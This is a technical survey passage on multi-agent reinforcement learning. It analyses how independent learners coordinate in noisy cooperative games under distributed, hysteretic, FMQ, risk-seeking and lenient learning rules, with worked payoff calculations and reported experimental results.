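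Agents can tell payoff noise from a partner's exploration sooner if they agree on periods in which nobody explores. While both hold their actions fixed, any variation in payoffs is noise, and a shift in payoffs between periods suggests that someone's behaviour has changed. *Learning to Coordinate Using Commitment Sequences in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2005) turned to a shared protocol after an earlier method had failed in fully stochastic games. The agents need a common clock, and they lose heavily if they hold the wrong pair of actions. Over 24 rounds of a against c, each agent loses 720 on average.

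If other agents playing action a report only their payoffs, and their partners behave like the agent's own, the agent gets a larger sample of the same mixture. It learns the average of −6.67 more precisely but is no closer to knowing where the −30s came from. Reports that include both partners' actions let the agent match each payoff to a pair of actions, but they require more messages and trust in the senders. Differences between agents can also help. If one agent's record for action a contains only 8s and 12s, its partners have probably settled on a, and the action is not a six-prize lottery.

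The shape of the payoff distribution is the easiest clue to obtain and the least reliable. In *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu and Amato, 2018), each agent estimates the whole distribution of its returns, judges how likely it is that a new sample reflects a partner's exploration or change of policy, and adjusts its learning rate for that sample. This can work when exploration produces a recognizable pattern, such as a rare, very low payoff among many similar ones. In the two worlds above, the distributions are identical, so their shape can't distinguish noise from exploration. In the three-action game, the shape can also mislead an agent, because b's payoffs of 14 and 0 look just like those from a norm worth 14 when the partner keeps deviating.

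### Agreeing on an order of play in advance

Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain (2021), in *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out how much agents can learn if they can agree on a plan before play starts but cannot communicate afterwards. They measured regret, the total payoff lost compared with always playing the best combination. Learning succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because the average loss per round then tends to zero.

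Their most favourable case has hidden actions but a common payoff, so both agents receive the same random draw. The agents start by playing every combination once in an agreed order. In the three-action game, one would play a, a, a, b, b, b, c, c, c while the other played a, b, c three times. Together, these nine rounds earn 123 less on average than nine rounds of a best norm, but both agents then know which pair produced each payoff. From then on, both give each pair a score, equal to its average payoff so far plus a bonus for pairs they have seldom tried, and each plays its part of the highest-scoring pair. Because their information is identical, they compute the same scores, and each can predict the other's move without seeing it. Regret grows only with log T, the best possible order even for a single learner.

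Lauer and Riedmiller (2004) used a related idea in *Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. As Matignon and colleagues describe the method, agents store values in lists and all select the same position, which stands for a joint action they cannot observe. The method has a proof of convergence, but the lists grow with the number of joint actions.

Chang and colleagues proved that when agents receive separate payoff draws, their rule can have regret proportional to T even if the agents see each other's actions. Each agent computes its scores from its own draws, so one may aim for (a,a) while the other aims for (c,c), and together they play a and c. This failure comes from the rule, not from the information available to the agents. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (2025), which gives players side information about payoffs, obtains regret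 of order √T both for hidden actions with a common payoff and for visible actions with separate draws.

When agents cannot see each other's actions and receive separate payoff draws, Chang and colleagues have them test every pair of actions several times in an agreed order, commit to the pair with the highest average payoff, and repeat the cycle with more tests and longer commitments. More tests make the agents less likely to disagree about the best pair, and regret grows only slightly faster than log T.

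This reasoning requires a single best pair, but the three-action game has two, (a,a) and (c,c). If the agents' payoffs are drawn separately, each agent is about equally likely to find either pair slightly ahead, however many tests they run. They would disagree in about half of their commitments, and their payoff while committed would average −10 per round. If they agreed in advance to treat averages within, say, 1.5 of each other as equal and to take the alphabetically first pair, both would choose a once they had tested enough. Yang and colleagues leave open whether partners share a draw, so anyone who relies on a rule of this kind has to find out.

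## Learning rules that give good payoffs extra weight

Agents that cannot agree on a plan in advance can still give bad payoffs less weight. In the noise-free version of the three-action game, an agent that plays action a gets less than 10 only when its partner plays something else, so discounting bad payoffs moves its estimate of a's value closer to what a is worth when both play it. Four learning rules for independent learners do this, and they differ mainly in how much they discount bad payoffs.

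### Never lowering a value

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, took the idea to its limit. In distributed Q-learning, the agent assumes that its partner will eventually play its part, so it values each action x at the highest payoff it has received for it:

Q_max(x) ← max(Q_max(x), r)

The value of action a rises to 10 the first time both agents play it, and no later payoff of −30 can lower it. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that agents using this rule find a best joint policy in any cooperative game without randomness, including games with many states.

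The proof for a game with one state assumes low starting values, so an action's value can never exceed the best payoff it can earn. If both agents keep exploring at rate ε, each pair of actions has at least an (ε/3)² chance of being played in each round, so every pair is eventually played. The values then reach 10 for a, 7 for b and 10 for c, and stay there. Because both agents receive the same payoff, each agent's highest value is the highest payoff in the table, and any action with that value belongs to a best norm.

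The three-action game has two best norms, so agents that choose at random between a and c will mismatch half the time. With a single best norm, they would now be coordinated. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, saw this happen in the penalty game with a penalty of 100. When the agents had no way to choose between the two best outcomes, only 50.6% of 3,000 runs ended at one of them, compared with 95.8% in the climbing game, which has only one best outcome.

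In Lauer and Riedmiller's solution, an agent keeps its current action until another action has a strictly higher value. Suppose the agents match on a before ever matching on c. Both receive 10 in the same round, which is more than either has received for any other action, so both switch to a. When they later match on c by exploring, c only ties with a, so neither agent switches. Matignon and colleagues report in their 2012 survey that all 500 runs succeeded in both games with this step added.

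Anyone implementing the rule should copy it from the survey, because the pseudocode in Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, leaves out the comparison with other actions. Taken literally, that pseudocode would move two agents from a to b the first time they matched on b, because 7 is higher than b's earlier value.

The guarantee does not cover speed. If both agents are at b and explore at a rate of 0.1, each plays a with probability 1/30 and c with probability 1/30. They match on a or c with probability 2/900 per round, so the first such match takes 450 rounds on average. At a rate of 0.01, it takes 45,000 rounds.

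It also assumes a fixed group whose members make every discovery together. In a population, one pair might first match on a and another on c. When members of the two pairs later meet, they lose 30 each time and never change, since the rule ignores bad payoffs.

With payoff noise, the guarantee no longer holds. The values in the three-action game become 12, 14 and 12, and a single payoff of 14 at b ranks b first permanently. Two agents at a that explore at a rate of 0.1 and share the payoff draw will match on b and receive 14 about once every 1,800 rounds. Both then move to b. In the partially stochastic climbing game, where the lesser equilibrium pays 14 or 0, Matignon and colleagues found that distributed Q-learning reached the best outcome in only 7% of runs.

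### Lowering values more slowly than raising them

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, also responds to bad payoffs, but more slowly than to good ones. It has two learning rates:

- if r ≥ Q: Q ← Q + α (r − Q)
- if r < Q: Q ← Q + β (r − Q), with β smaller than α

Setting β to α gives ordinary Q-learning. Setting β to zero gives a gradual version of the distributed rule, in which values only rise.

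Against a partner whose behaviour does not change, the hysteretic estimate moves towards a resting value, where the expected upward and downward steps balance. It keeps fluctuating around that value because the learning rates are constant. The resting value is a weighted average of the payoffs, in which a payoff below it counts β/α times as much as a payoff above it. Statisticians call this average the expectile at level α/(α + β). It is the number that minimizes the average squared error under the same weights. Equal rates give level 0.5, which is the mean, and β/α = 0.1 gives level 0.91. As β/α approaches zero, the expectile approaches the highest payoff.

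Let ρ stand for β/α. In the noise-free version against a uniform partner, a pays 10, 0 or −30 equally often. If a's resting value lies between 0 and 10, then 10 has a weight of 1 and the other two payoffs each have a weight of ρ:

- for a: (10 − 30ρ) / (1 + 2ρ)
- for b: 7 / (1 + 2ρ)

Action a leads if 10 − 30ρ > 7, or ρ < 0.1. In general, ρ must be less than the payoff difference between the best and safe norms divided by the mismatch penalty, here 3/30. In the six-action game, three partner actions trigger the penalty for a, so the limit falls to 3/90, or 0.033.

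With payoff noise, a uniform partner produces six equally likely payoffs for each action. They are 12, 8, 5, −5, −20 and −40 for a, and 14, 5, 5, 0, −5 and −5 for b. When ρ is small, only the top payoff lies above the resting value:

- for a: (12 − 52ρ) / (1 + 5ρ)
- for b: 14 / (1 + 5ρ)

Action b now leads however small ρ is. The formula for a holds up to ρ = 0.043, above which 8 also lies above its resting value, but b leads at every larger ratio too:

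| β/α | a, noise-free | b, noise-free | a, with payoff noise | b, with payoff noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.00 | 12.00 | 14.00 |
| 0.01 | 9.51 | 6.86 | 10.93 | 13.33 |
| 0.05 | 7.73 | 6.36 | 7.73 | 11.20 |
| 0.1 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 9.33 |
| 0.2 | 2.86 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 7.00 |
| 1 | −6.67 | 2.33 | −6.67 | 2.33 |

At ratios of 0.05 and 0.1, noise leaves a's resting value unchanged but raises b's considerably. Noise changes an expectile only when it spreads the payoffs from one pair of actions to both sides of that expectile. At a ratio of 0.1, the payoffs of 8 and 12 both lie above a's resting value of 5.83, so they count the same as two payoffs of 10. The payoffs of 14 and 0 lie on opposite sides of b's resting value, so the 14 counts ten times as much as the 0.

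The result therefore depends on the size of the noise in the safe norm's payoff. If matching on b gave a payoff of 6 or 8 instead of 0 or 14, the average would still be 7, but a would again lead at any ratio below 0.1.

Matignon and colleagues tested the rule on the climbing game and on the penalty game with a penalty of 100, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. They used Boltzmann exploration with a starting temperature of 5,000, multiplied by 0.99 each round. Each of the 3,000 runs lasted 7,500 rounds and counted as a success if the last pair of actions gave the highest possible payoff. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 99.5% of runs in the climbing game and 99.8% in the penalty game, compared with 12.1% and 64% for ordinary Q-learners.

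Both of these games have fixed payoffs. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007) left random payoffs to future work in a French companion paper, *Un algorithme Décentralisé d'Apprentissage par Renforcement Multi-Agents Coopératifs*, because the learner would have to distinguish noise from its partners' actions. Matignon and colleagues later tested hysteretic learners on the noisy climbing games, where 82% of runs succeeded in the partially stochastic version and none in the fully stochastic one.

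The resting values are consistent with the drop from nearly 100% to 82%. With a ratio of 0.1 and a uniform partner, the first agent in the plain climbing game values a at 6.67 and b at 4.76. Replacing b's payoff of 7 with either 14 or 0 raises the value of b to 6.13, which cuts a's lead from 1.91 to 0.54.

A very small β has a drawback even without noise, because the agent adapts slowly when its partner changes permanently. If the partner moves from a to b and the agent keeps playing a, the agent's payoffs fall to 0. Halving an estimate of 10 takes 69 such payoffs when β = 0.01 and seven when β = 0.1.

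The right β also depends on how much the agents explore. The 2012 survey notes that agents need to be more optimistic when others explore more, and its settings for β range from 0.01 to 0.05. In the noise-free version, a ratio below 0.1 removes the exploration limit that applies to learners that average their payoffs. If the partner has settled on a but explores at a rate of 0.6, an averaging learner values b above a, but a hysteretic learner with a ratio of 0.1 values a at 8.4 and b at 5.

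### Rewarding an action for how often its best payoff comes

Kapetanakis and Kudenko left the ordinary Q-learning update alone and changed how the agent chooses. Their rule is the FMQ heuristic, short for "frequency maximum Q-value". It scores each action as follows:

E(x) = Q(x) + C × F(x) × R_max(x)

R_max(x) is the highest payoff the agent has received for x, F(x) is the share of its plays of x that earned that payoff, and C is a weight that the designer sets. A high payoff that comes rarely adds less to E than one that comes often. The agent then uses Boltzmann exploration with E in place of Q.

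In the noise-free version against a uniform partner, each action earns its best payoff a third of the time:

- for a: −6.67 + C × 10/3
- for b: 2.33 + C × 7/3

The average for b is 9 higher than the average for a, but each unit of C raises a's bonus by 1 more than b's. So a scores higher when C exceeds 9. At C = 10, a scores 26.67 and b scores 25.67.

This is equivalent to the hysteretic threshold. Adding the bonus gives the best payoff 1 + C times the weight of the others, so C = 9 gives it ten times the weight, as a ratio of 0.1 does. In the six-action game, C has to exceed 29.

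With payoff noise, the highest payoffs are 12 for a and 14 for b, and each comes once in six plays:

- for a: −6.67 + C × 12/6 = −6.67 + 2C
- for b: 2.33 + C × 14/6 = 2.33 + 2.33C

Action b outscores a by 9 + C/3, so raising C makes the problem worse. At C = 10, a scores 13.33 and b scores 25.67. The frequency does not help because a payoff of 12 from a is just as rare as a payoff of 14 from b.

In the partially stochastic climbing game, taking frequency into account helps. If the partner chooses uniformly at random, a yields its payoff of 11 one time in three, but b yields 14 only one time in six. With C = 10, both agents score a at 30.3 and no other action above 23.7. But in the fully stochastic game that Matignon and colleagues used, a's top payoff of 12 also comes only one time in six, and a scores lowest at 13.7, compared with 17.7 for b and 23.7 for c.

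The test results fit these scores. Kapetanakis and Kudenko report in their abstract that their agents converged "almost always" to the best outcome despite high mismatch penalties. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of 5,000 rounds for each game. Their FMQ learners reached the best outcome in every trial of the penalty game and the plain and partially stochastic climbing games, but in 21% of trials of the fully stochastic climbing game.

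These results depend on a suitable exploration schedule. Matignon and colleagues plotted runs of the climbing game with C = 10 and a temperature of 499e^(−0.006k) + 1 in round k. The agents first tried all pairs of actions at high temperatures and coordinated as the temperature fell. With a constant exploration rate of 0.1, FMQ succeeded in only 23% of runs.

The original rule can keep agents on a worse norm because, when an action earns a new best payoff, the rule restarts the count of best payoffs but not the count of plays. Suppose two agents in the noise-free version have settled on b, and one has tried a 20 times without a match. When they then match on a, that agent's count of best payoffs for a restarts at 1, but its count of plays is 21, so F(a) is 1/21. With C = 10, the bonus for a is 4.8, while b scores close to 77. The agent will therefore play a, the better norm, only when it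 explores.

### What the thresholds leave out

The calculations assume a partner that chooses uniformly among its actions, so they describe only the start of learning. The resting values and scores shift as soon as the agents favour some actions.

The published tests on the penalty game used a penalty of 100 and a payoff of 2 for matching on b. With these payoffs, a ranks above b against a uniform partner only if the hysteretic ratio is below 0.08 or, for FMQ, C is above 11.5. Matignon and colleagues used a ratio of 0.1 and C = 10, which put b first, yet over 99% of runs with each rule ended at a best outcome. This is probably because chance can overturn b's small lead. If the partner happens to play a 40% of the time, b 33% and c 27%, the hysteretic values become 2.8 for a and 1.7 for b, and the FMQ scores become 17 for a and 7.3 for b. The agent then plays a more often, which gives its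 partner more reason to do the same.

Payoff noise in the three-action game can also cause problems after exploration has stopped and the agents have settled on one norm. The hysteretic value is then (12 + 8ρ)/(1 + ρ) at norm a and 14/(1 + ρ) at norm b, so the best norm, a, has the higher value only if ρ exceeds 0.25. The FMQ scores are 10 + 6C at a and 7 + 7C at b, so a scores higher only if C is below 3.

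The top payoff has to count more than ten times as much as the others to outweigh the mismatches with a uniform partner in the noise-free version, but less than four times as much to rank the settled norms correctly under noise, so no single setting of either rule does both.

Agents that do reach a best norm can still stay there. With a ratio of 0.1, an agent at norm a values a at 11.6. If it tries b while its partner stays at a, it receives 5 or −5, which gives b a resting value of 4.1. The safe norm is just as stable, since an agent there values b at 12.7 and a at 4.1.

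### Letting the frequency set the amount of optimism

*A study of FMQ heuristic* also repairs the counting problem and removes the weight C. The result is recursive FMQ, which keeps an ordinary Q-value, a highest payoff R_max and a running frequency F for each action. After each play of x, the agent updates F(x):

- if r is higher than R_max(x): set R_max(x) to r and F(x) to 1
- if r equals R_max(x): F(x) ← (1 − α_f) F(x) + α_f
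- if r is lower: F(x) ← (1 − α_f) F(x)

Here α_f is the learning rate for the frequency. The agent then scores the action by mixing its ordinary value with its highest payoff:

E(x) = (1 − F(x)) Q(x) + F(x) R_max(x)

As in distributed Q-learning, it keeps its current action until another scores strictly higher.

Resetting F to 1 solves the problem of late discovery. In the noise-free version, two agents playing b score b at no more than 7. When they first match on a, both raise their score for a to 10 and switch to it. They then receive 10 in most rounds, so F(a) stays near 1 and they remain optimistic about a. If the payoffs vary, F falls and the score moves towards the average.

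The reset is essential. Against a uniform partner in the noise-free version, F would settle at 1/3 for each action, giving scores of −1.1 for a and 3.9 for b. With payoff noise, F would settle at 1/6, giving −3.6 for a and 4.3 for b. So this rule, too, favours b when the partner behaves unpredictably for a long time.

Once the agents have settled, however, recursive FMQ ranks the norms correctly even with payoff noise. Each norm yields its top payoff half the time, so F is about 1/2. Norm a scores (10 + 12)/2 = 11 and norm b scores (7 + 14)/2 = 10.5.

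With a margin of only 0.5, reaching a depends on the order in which the agents receive high payoffs. Suppose the agents share each draw and have been at b for some time. The first 12 at a raises a's score to 12, above b's 10.5, and both switch. But if they have already received a 12 and then receive their first 14 at b, b's score jumps to 14 and both move there. F(b) then falls slowly. With α_f = 0.01, b's score takes about 190 rounds to drop to 11. By then a's score has probably fallen too, because each agent occasionally tries a while its partner is at b. If the agents receive separate draws, they may not switch in the same round.

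Matignon and colleagues tested the rule with α = 0.1, α_f = 0.05 and a constant exploration rate of 0.1. It reached the best outcome in every run of the plain and partially stochastic climbing games and the penalty game, and in 35% of runs of the fully stochastic climbing game. In their 2012 survey, they set α_f to 0.01 and halved each agent's exploration, and the share of runs reaching the best outcome in the fully stochastic game rose to 58%.

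The survey also includes a larger penalty game for two to five agents. In its noisy version, the lesser equilibrium sometimes yields 12, more than the 10 from a best equilibrium, much like b's payoff of 14 in the three-action game. Recursive FMQ reached a best outcome in 99%, 99%, 92% and 94% of runs with two, three, four and five agents, respectively, whereas distributed Q-learning never did. This is encouraging, but the best outcomes in that game always yield 10, so F can stay near 1 once the agents coordinate. In the three-action game, the best norms are also noisy, and F falls to about 1/2.

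Matignon and colleagues found the settings by trial and error, and used an α_f of 0.01 for two or three agents, 0.001 for four and 0.0001 for five. Exploration by at least one agent is more frequent in larger groups, so F has to fall more slowly to keep the agents optimistic.

Both versions of FMQ also need payoffs that repeat exactly. If the noise is continuous, as with a sensor reading, the agent almost never receives its highest payoff a second time. F then falls towards zero, and the rule becomes close to ordinary Q-learning. Rounding the payoffs would avoid this, but the designer would have to choose how coarsely to round. According to the survey, recursive FMQ works only for games with a single state.

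### Optimism as an attitude to risk

The rules so far are heuristics, and apart from distributed Q-learning they have no general guarantee. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* derives a similar preference for good payoffs from the theory of risk. A risk-seeking agent values a gamble at more than its average payoff. One standard way to express this attitude uses a parameter λ above zero, which the paper calls β:

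value = (1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × payoff))

When λ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as λ grows, it approaches the highest payoff.

The formula can also be read as a form of optimism. The agent gets the same value if it imagines the most favourable behaviour by its partner but subtracts a penalty for departing from the partner's actual behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, divided by λ. When λ is small, the penalty is large, so the agent stays close to what it has observed.

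Suppose λ = 0.2 in the noise-free version of the three-action game, and the partner plays uniformly at random. An agent considering action *a* imagines a partner that plays *a* 88% of the time, which would earn the agent 8.8 on average. Subtracting a penalty of 3.65 for this optimism leaves a value of 5.1. The value of *b* is 3.5, so *a* has the higher value, as it does whenever λ exceeds about 0.118.

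The paper tests this in the small grid world where risk-neutral agents gathered at the lesser equilibrium even with exact action values. Optimistic agents, also with exact values, spent most of their time at the best position. The comparison isolates the effect of optimism well because neither kind of agent had to estimate action values. However, the rewards in this grid world are fixed, so the comparison does not test whether optimism still helps when payoffs are noisy.

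In the paper's second experiment, two agents balance a ball on a table, this time learning from samples. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 on average, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. The standard deviation between runs was 1.6 for the optimistic setting and 2.0 for hysteretic Q-learning, so the difference between them is modest evidence that the optimistic setting performs better.

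The theory also does not guarantee the best norm. The paper proves that when each agent plays one fixed action in each state, its optimistic gradient method can stop at any Nash equilibrium and only at those. In the three-action game, everyone playing b is a Nash equilibrium, so the method can stop there.

### Mistaking luck for quality

The main objection to all of these rules is that a good payoff may be due as much to luck as to the partner's choice. An agent that expects the 14 at b every time will get less than that half the time.

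The risk-seeking theory's definitions apply optimism to the agents' choices and take an ordinary average over random changes of state. If an agent knew the average payoff for every pair of actions, it could apply the formula to those averages and prefer action a despite the noise. The paper's algorithm for learning from samples lacks this protection because it assumes that each pair of actions always leads to the same next state and puts each observed payoff directly into the exponential. In the three-action game with payoff noise, the algorithm would value a at 5.8 and b at 6.9 when λ = 0.2, and b has the higher value at every other λ too.

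The objection is most serious in games that ordinary learners can solve. Matignon and colleagues tested a game with several states in which the lesser outcome pays 14 or 0 at random. With no mismatch penalty, ordinary Q-learners reached the better outcome in all 200 runs, and distributed Q-learners reached the lesser one in all 200. With a penalty of 100, the ordinary learners succeeded in 12% of runs and the distributed learners still in none. The hysteretic learners, which are moderately optimistic, did better, but succeeded in only 39%.

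In *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) say that solving one coordination problem often leaves a learner vulnerable to others, and give hysteretic Q-learning as an example. One response is to start optimistic and become less so with experience, as lenient learners do.

Optimistic agents can also be slow to avoid harm. In a pursuit task from the 2012 survey, two predators incur a penalty of 50 if they collide or if one attacks the prey without support. Over the last 1,000 trials, distributed Q-learners incurred 6,109 penalties, hysteretic learners 3,333 and ordinary learners 2,325. The hysteretic learners incurred more penalties than the ordinary learners but also caught the most prey, about 40 per trial, compared with about 25 for the distributed learners.

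Matignon and colleagues found that every failed run in the multi-agent penalty game and the game with several states ended with the agents coordinated on a lesser equilibrium. In the three-action game, such a failure would look like success to an observer who did not know the payoff table, because both agents would play b in nearly every round, average about 7 and hardly ever incur the mismatch penalty. Failure is easier to spot when distributed learners lack a way to choose between two best norms, because they can get stuck playing a against c and lose an average of 30 each round.

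If an agent's estimate for an action is far above its average payoff while nobody is exploring, payoff noise has inflated the estimate, and the agent may prefer that action because of lucky draws. With exploration switched off at the safe norm, a distributed learner values b at 14 and a hysteretic learner with a ratio of 0.1 values it at 12.7, though both earn 7 on average. At norm a, they value a at 12 and 11.6 and earn 10 on average.

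## Lenient learning, which forgives early failures

Hysteretic Q-learning and FMQ fix the amount of optimism in advance, but in the three-action game no fixed amount suits both the start and the end of learning. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013; revised from a 2005 technical report) describes learners whose optimism decreases over time. A lenient learner ignores most low payoffs at first, because its partner is still trying actions that it will later give up. As the partner settles, the learner counts more of the low payoffs, until it becomes an ordinary averaging learner.

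Their first evidence that lenience should fade came from an evolutionary algorithm. Two agents each searched 1,024 actions and scored each action by its best payoff with several of the partner's actions. The payoffs formed a broad peak of height 950 and a narrow one of height 1,050. When the agents tried each action with only one partner action, the final payoff averaged 960 over 250 runs. With ten partner actions, it averaged 1,042. Agents that used ten for five generations and then two averaged 1,047, significantly more than with any fixed number from one to ten. Every version used the same number of payoff evaluations, so a large fixed number left fewer generations. The fading schedule also had the highest average on three of four other test problems, and on the fourth no version was clearly better than the others. None of these problems had payoff noise.

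### Rating an action by the best of several payoffs

In the simplest form of lenience, an agent collects N payoffs for an action and updates its estimate with the highest of them. If the partner's behaviour stays the same, the average of that highest payoff is

value(x) = sum over payoffs v of v × [P(r ≤ v)^N − P(r < v)^N]

where r is a single payoff for action x. The bracket is the probability that v is the highest of the N payoffs. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, give an equivalent formula.

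Take action a in the noise-free version, with N = 2 and a uniform partner. The higher payoff is 10 unless both tries miss, which gives a probability of 5/9. It is −30 only if both tries hit the penalty, with probability 1/9. The value is therefore 50/9 − 30/9 = 2.22. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| N | a, noise-free | b, noise-free | a, with payoff noise | b, with payoff noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
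| 1 | −6.67 | 2.33 | −6.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 3.89 | 3.17 | 5.94 |
| 3 | 5.93 | 4.93 | 6.90 | 7.98 |
| 5 | 8.56 | 6.08 | 9.62 | 10.21 |
| 10 | 9.83 | 6.88 | 11.29 | 12.54 |

Without noise, three payoffs are enough to put action a ahead. With N payoffs and a mismatch penalty of size m, a leads if m is below 3 × (3^N − 2^N), which is 15 for two payoffs, 57 for three and 195 for four. The six-action game needs five payoffs.

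With payoff noise, b stays ahead for every N. Its lead shrinks to 0.59 at N = 5 and then grows towards 2, the difference between the lucky 14 at b and the lucky 12 at a. Collecting more than five payoffs therefore strengthens the agent's preference for b, the wrong action.

Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, put such values into the replicator equations, a model from evolutionary biology in which an action's share grows when it does better than average. They used them to map the basins of attraction of two coordination games, which are the starting points that lead learners to each equilibrium. Lenience made the best outcome more likely, and the degree of lenience mattered far more than the agents' learning algorithm.

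In the noise-free version, if the partner plays only a and b, an averaging learner prefers a once the partner plays it more than 41% of the time. For a learner that takes the best of three payoffs, the threshold is 32%, and for one that takes the best of ten, it is 11%. The safe norm is still stable, because if the partner plays a just 1% of the time, the learner would have to take the best of 120 payoffs to prefer a.

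The equations describe an agent that updates all its actions equally often, whereas a Q-learner updates only the action it plays. *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning* (Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls, 2011) found that lenient Q-learners in a stag hunt strayed considerably from the predicted paths, and that where they ended depended on their starting values. When the agents divided the learning rate by the probability of playing the action, they followed the predictions closely, and more starting points led to the best equilibrium than without lenience. The paper concludes that lenience is the safe choice for cooperative learning, but both games it tested have fixed payoffs. The last two columns of the table show why the advice does not carry over to the three-action game.

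### The original algorithm

Panait and colleagues did not have their reinforcement learners store N payoffs. Each action x has its own temperature T(x), which starts at 500. In every round, the agent does the following:

1. It chooses an action by Boltzmann exploration, using the lowest of its actions' temperatures.
2. It multiplies the temperature of the chosen action by 0.995.
3. If the payoff is at least as high as the action's Q-value, it updates the Q-value with α = 0.05.
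4. If the payoff is lower, it makes the same update with probability 0.01 + 2.5^(−2T), and otherwise ignores the payoff.

The paper's text describes the 0.01 as a lasting chance of *ignoring* a low payoff, but in the pseudocode it is the minimum chance of *accepting* one. The steps above follow the pseudocode.

While an action is hot, the agent ignores 99% of its low payoffs. That share is still 98% after about 1,060 plays of the action, but it falls to 50% after 1,430 and 10% after 1,790, so most of the shift from ignoring low payoffs to averaging them in happens within a few hundred plays. An action cools only when the agent plays it, so the agent stays lenient longer towards actions it rarely plays.

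### What cooling can and cannot repair

An agent that accepts low payoffs with probability p lowers its estimate, on average, as fast as a hysteretic learner with β/α = p. Its estimate fluctuates more because it makes a few full-sized drops instead of many small ones. With α = 0.05, one accepted payoff of −40 lowers the estimate from 11 to 8.45.

The thresholds for hysteretic learning therefore apply here too, but a lenient learner's ratio rises as it learns. It starts below 0.1, which suits early learning in the noise-free version, and ends above 0.25, which is needed at the end when payoffs are noisy. With the original settings, the ratio reaches 0.1 after about 1,190 plays of an action and 0.25 after about 1,290.

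Cooling thus corrects estimates that lucky payoffs have inflated. If both agents keep playing b, their estimate for b falls from nearly 14 to 7, and if they keep playing a, their estimate for a falls from nearly 12 to 10.

Payoff noise puts b ahead against a uniform partner at every ratio, so agents can still start towards b, but cooling may move them away from it later. Panait and colleagues show a run of the fully stochastic climbing game in which both agents came to value b at 14, twice its true average. Because they played b often, its temperature fell and low payoffs began to lower its estimate. Both agents then tried other actions. Action a still had a high temperature, so its high payoffs raised its estimate while most of its low payoffs had no effect, and both agents ended up playing a.

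Something similar could happen in the three-action game. At a ratio of 0.01, noise and a partner that plays uniformly at random bring the estimate for action a to about 10.9. Once both agents play action b, its estimate drops below 10.9 after roughly 1,310 plays.

The climbing game, however, has only one best outcome, whereas here a and c look equally good to agents leaving b. One may go to a and the other to c. While both actions are hot, the agents ignore nearly all of the resulting losses. If they are still choosing evenly between a and c when these actions cool, each action averages −10, and b looks better again. If a partner mixes a and c, it must play a more than 92.5% of the time for a to average more than an agent's stored value of 7 for b.

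Temperatures also never rise. After an agent has tried action a many times against an unpredictable partner, the action has a low temperature and a poor estimate, and nothing in the algorithm makes the agent lenient again.

### Results on the climbing games

Panait and colleagues ran ten trials of 1,000 runs on each game, with 7,500 rounds per run. They recorded the action each agent valued most at the end of each run. On average, 992.4 runs per thousand reached the best outcome in the plain climbing game, 999.0 in the partially stochastic version and 935.2 in the fully stochastic one. The failures in the fully stochastic game were spread almost evenly over three worse outcomes.

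Tang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *An Optimal Rewiring Strategy for Reinforcement Social Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, cite the last result as "more than 93.5%". The wording comes from the original report, whose table only just supports it. In 30 further trials of 1,000 runs, Sullivan and colleagues got 99.2%, 99.8% and 92.9% on the three games, so the result is repeatable, at least by a team that shares members with the first. The last result is strong for a game in which FMQ reached the best outcome in only about 40% of runs in the first team's own tests. Panait's team chose its settings after trying various values, so the figures describe a tuned learner.

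The tests on the penalty game are less informative. Every lenient pair reached a best outcome, about half on a and half on c, but the penalty was only 10, the payoff for matching on b was only 2, and the payoffs were fixed. None of the four games combines two best norms, a heavy penalty and payoff noise, as the three-action game does.

Lenience also has to be mutual. When Sullivan and colleagues paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner, the pair reached the best outcome of the fully stochastic game in only 2.6 runs per thousand, compared with 464 for two ordinary learners. The mixed pair failed in a similar way in the partially stochastic game. The ordinary learner counted every payoff, so it quickly formed low estimates of a and b and kept choosing c. The lenient learner was still optimistic about a and b but eventually had to choose c too. A designer who can change only some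 of the agents may therefore make coordination worse by making those agents lenient.

### LMRL2

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, revised the algorithm and called the result LMRL2. The agent now accepts a low payoff with probability

1 − e^(−1/(θT))

where T is the action's temperature, which starts at 50, and θ sets how long lenience lasts. At θ = 1 the agent accepts 2% of low payoffs at the start. The learning rate is 0.1, and the cooling factor is still 0.995.

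The agent also now uses the mean temperature of its actions, instead of the lowest, to control exploration, and it stops exploring when that mean drops below 2. With three actions, this cannot happen until the agent has played each at least 420 times and at least 1,900 rounds have passed. An agent that favours b early must therefore keep sampling a and c.

A lenient learner that starts with a Q-value above an action's highest possible payoff ignores nearly every payoff it receives from that action. In the plain climbing game, where the best payoff is 11, success fell quickly once the starting values rose above 10. Wei and Luke by default start every action at the lowest payoff in the game, which would be −40 in the three-action game. A designer who does not know the lowest payoff can instead start each action at the first payoff it earns, but then a lucky first payoff keeps the Q-value too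 high for as long as the action's temperature is high.

LMRL2 also handles games with several states. After each move, the agent mixes a tenth of the next state's mean temperature into the temperature of the action it just played. Agents often visit early states far more than later ones, so without this step the early states could cool before good payoffs from later states reached them. Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2017) extended lenience to neural-network learners.

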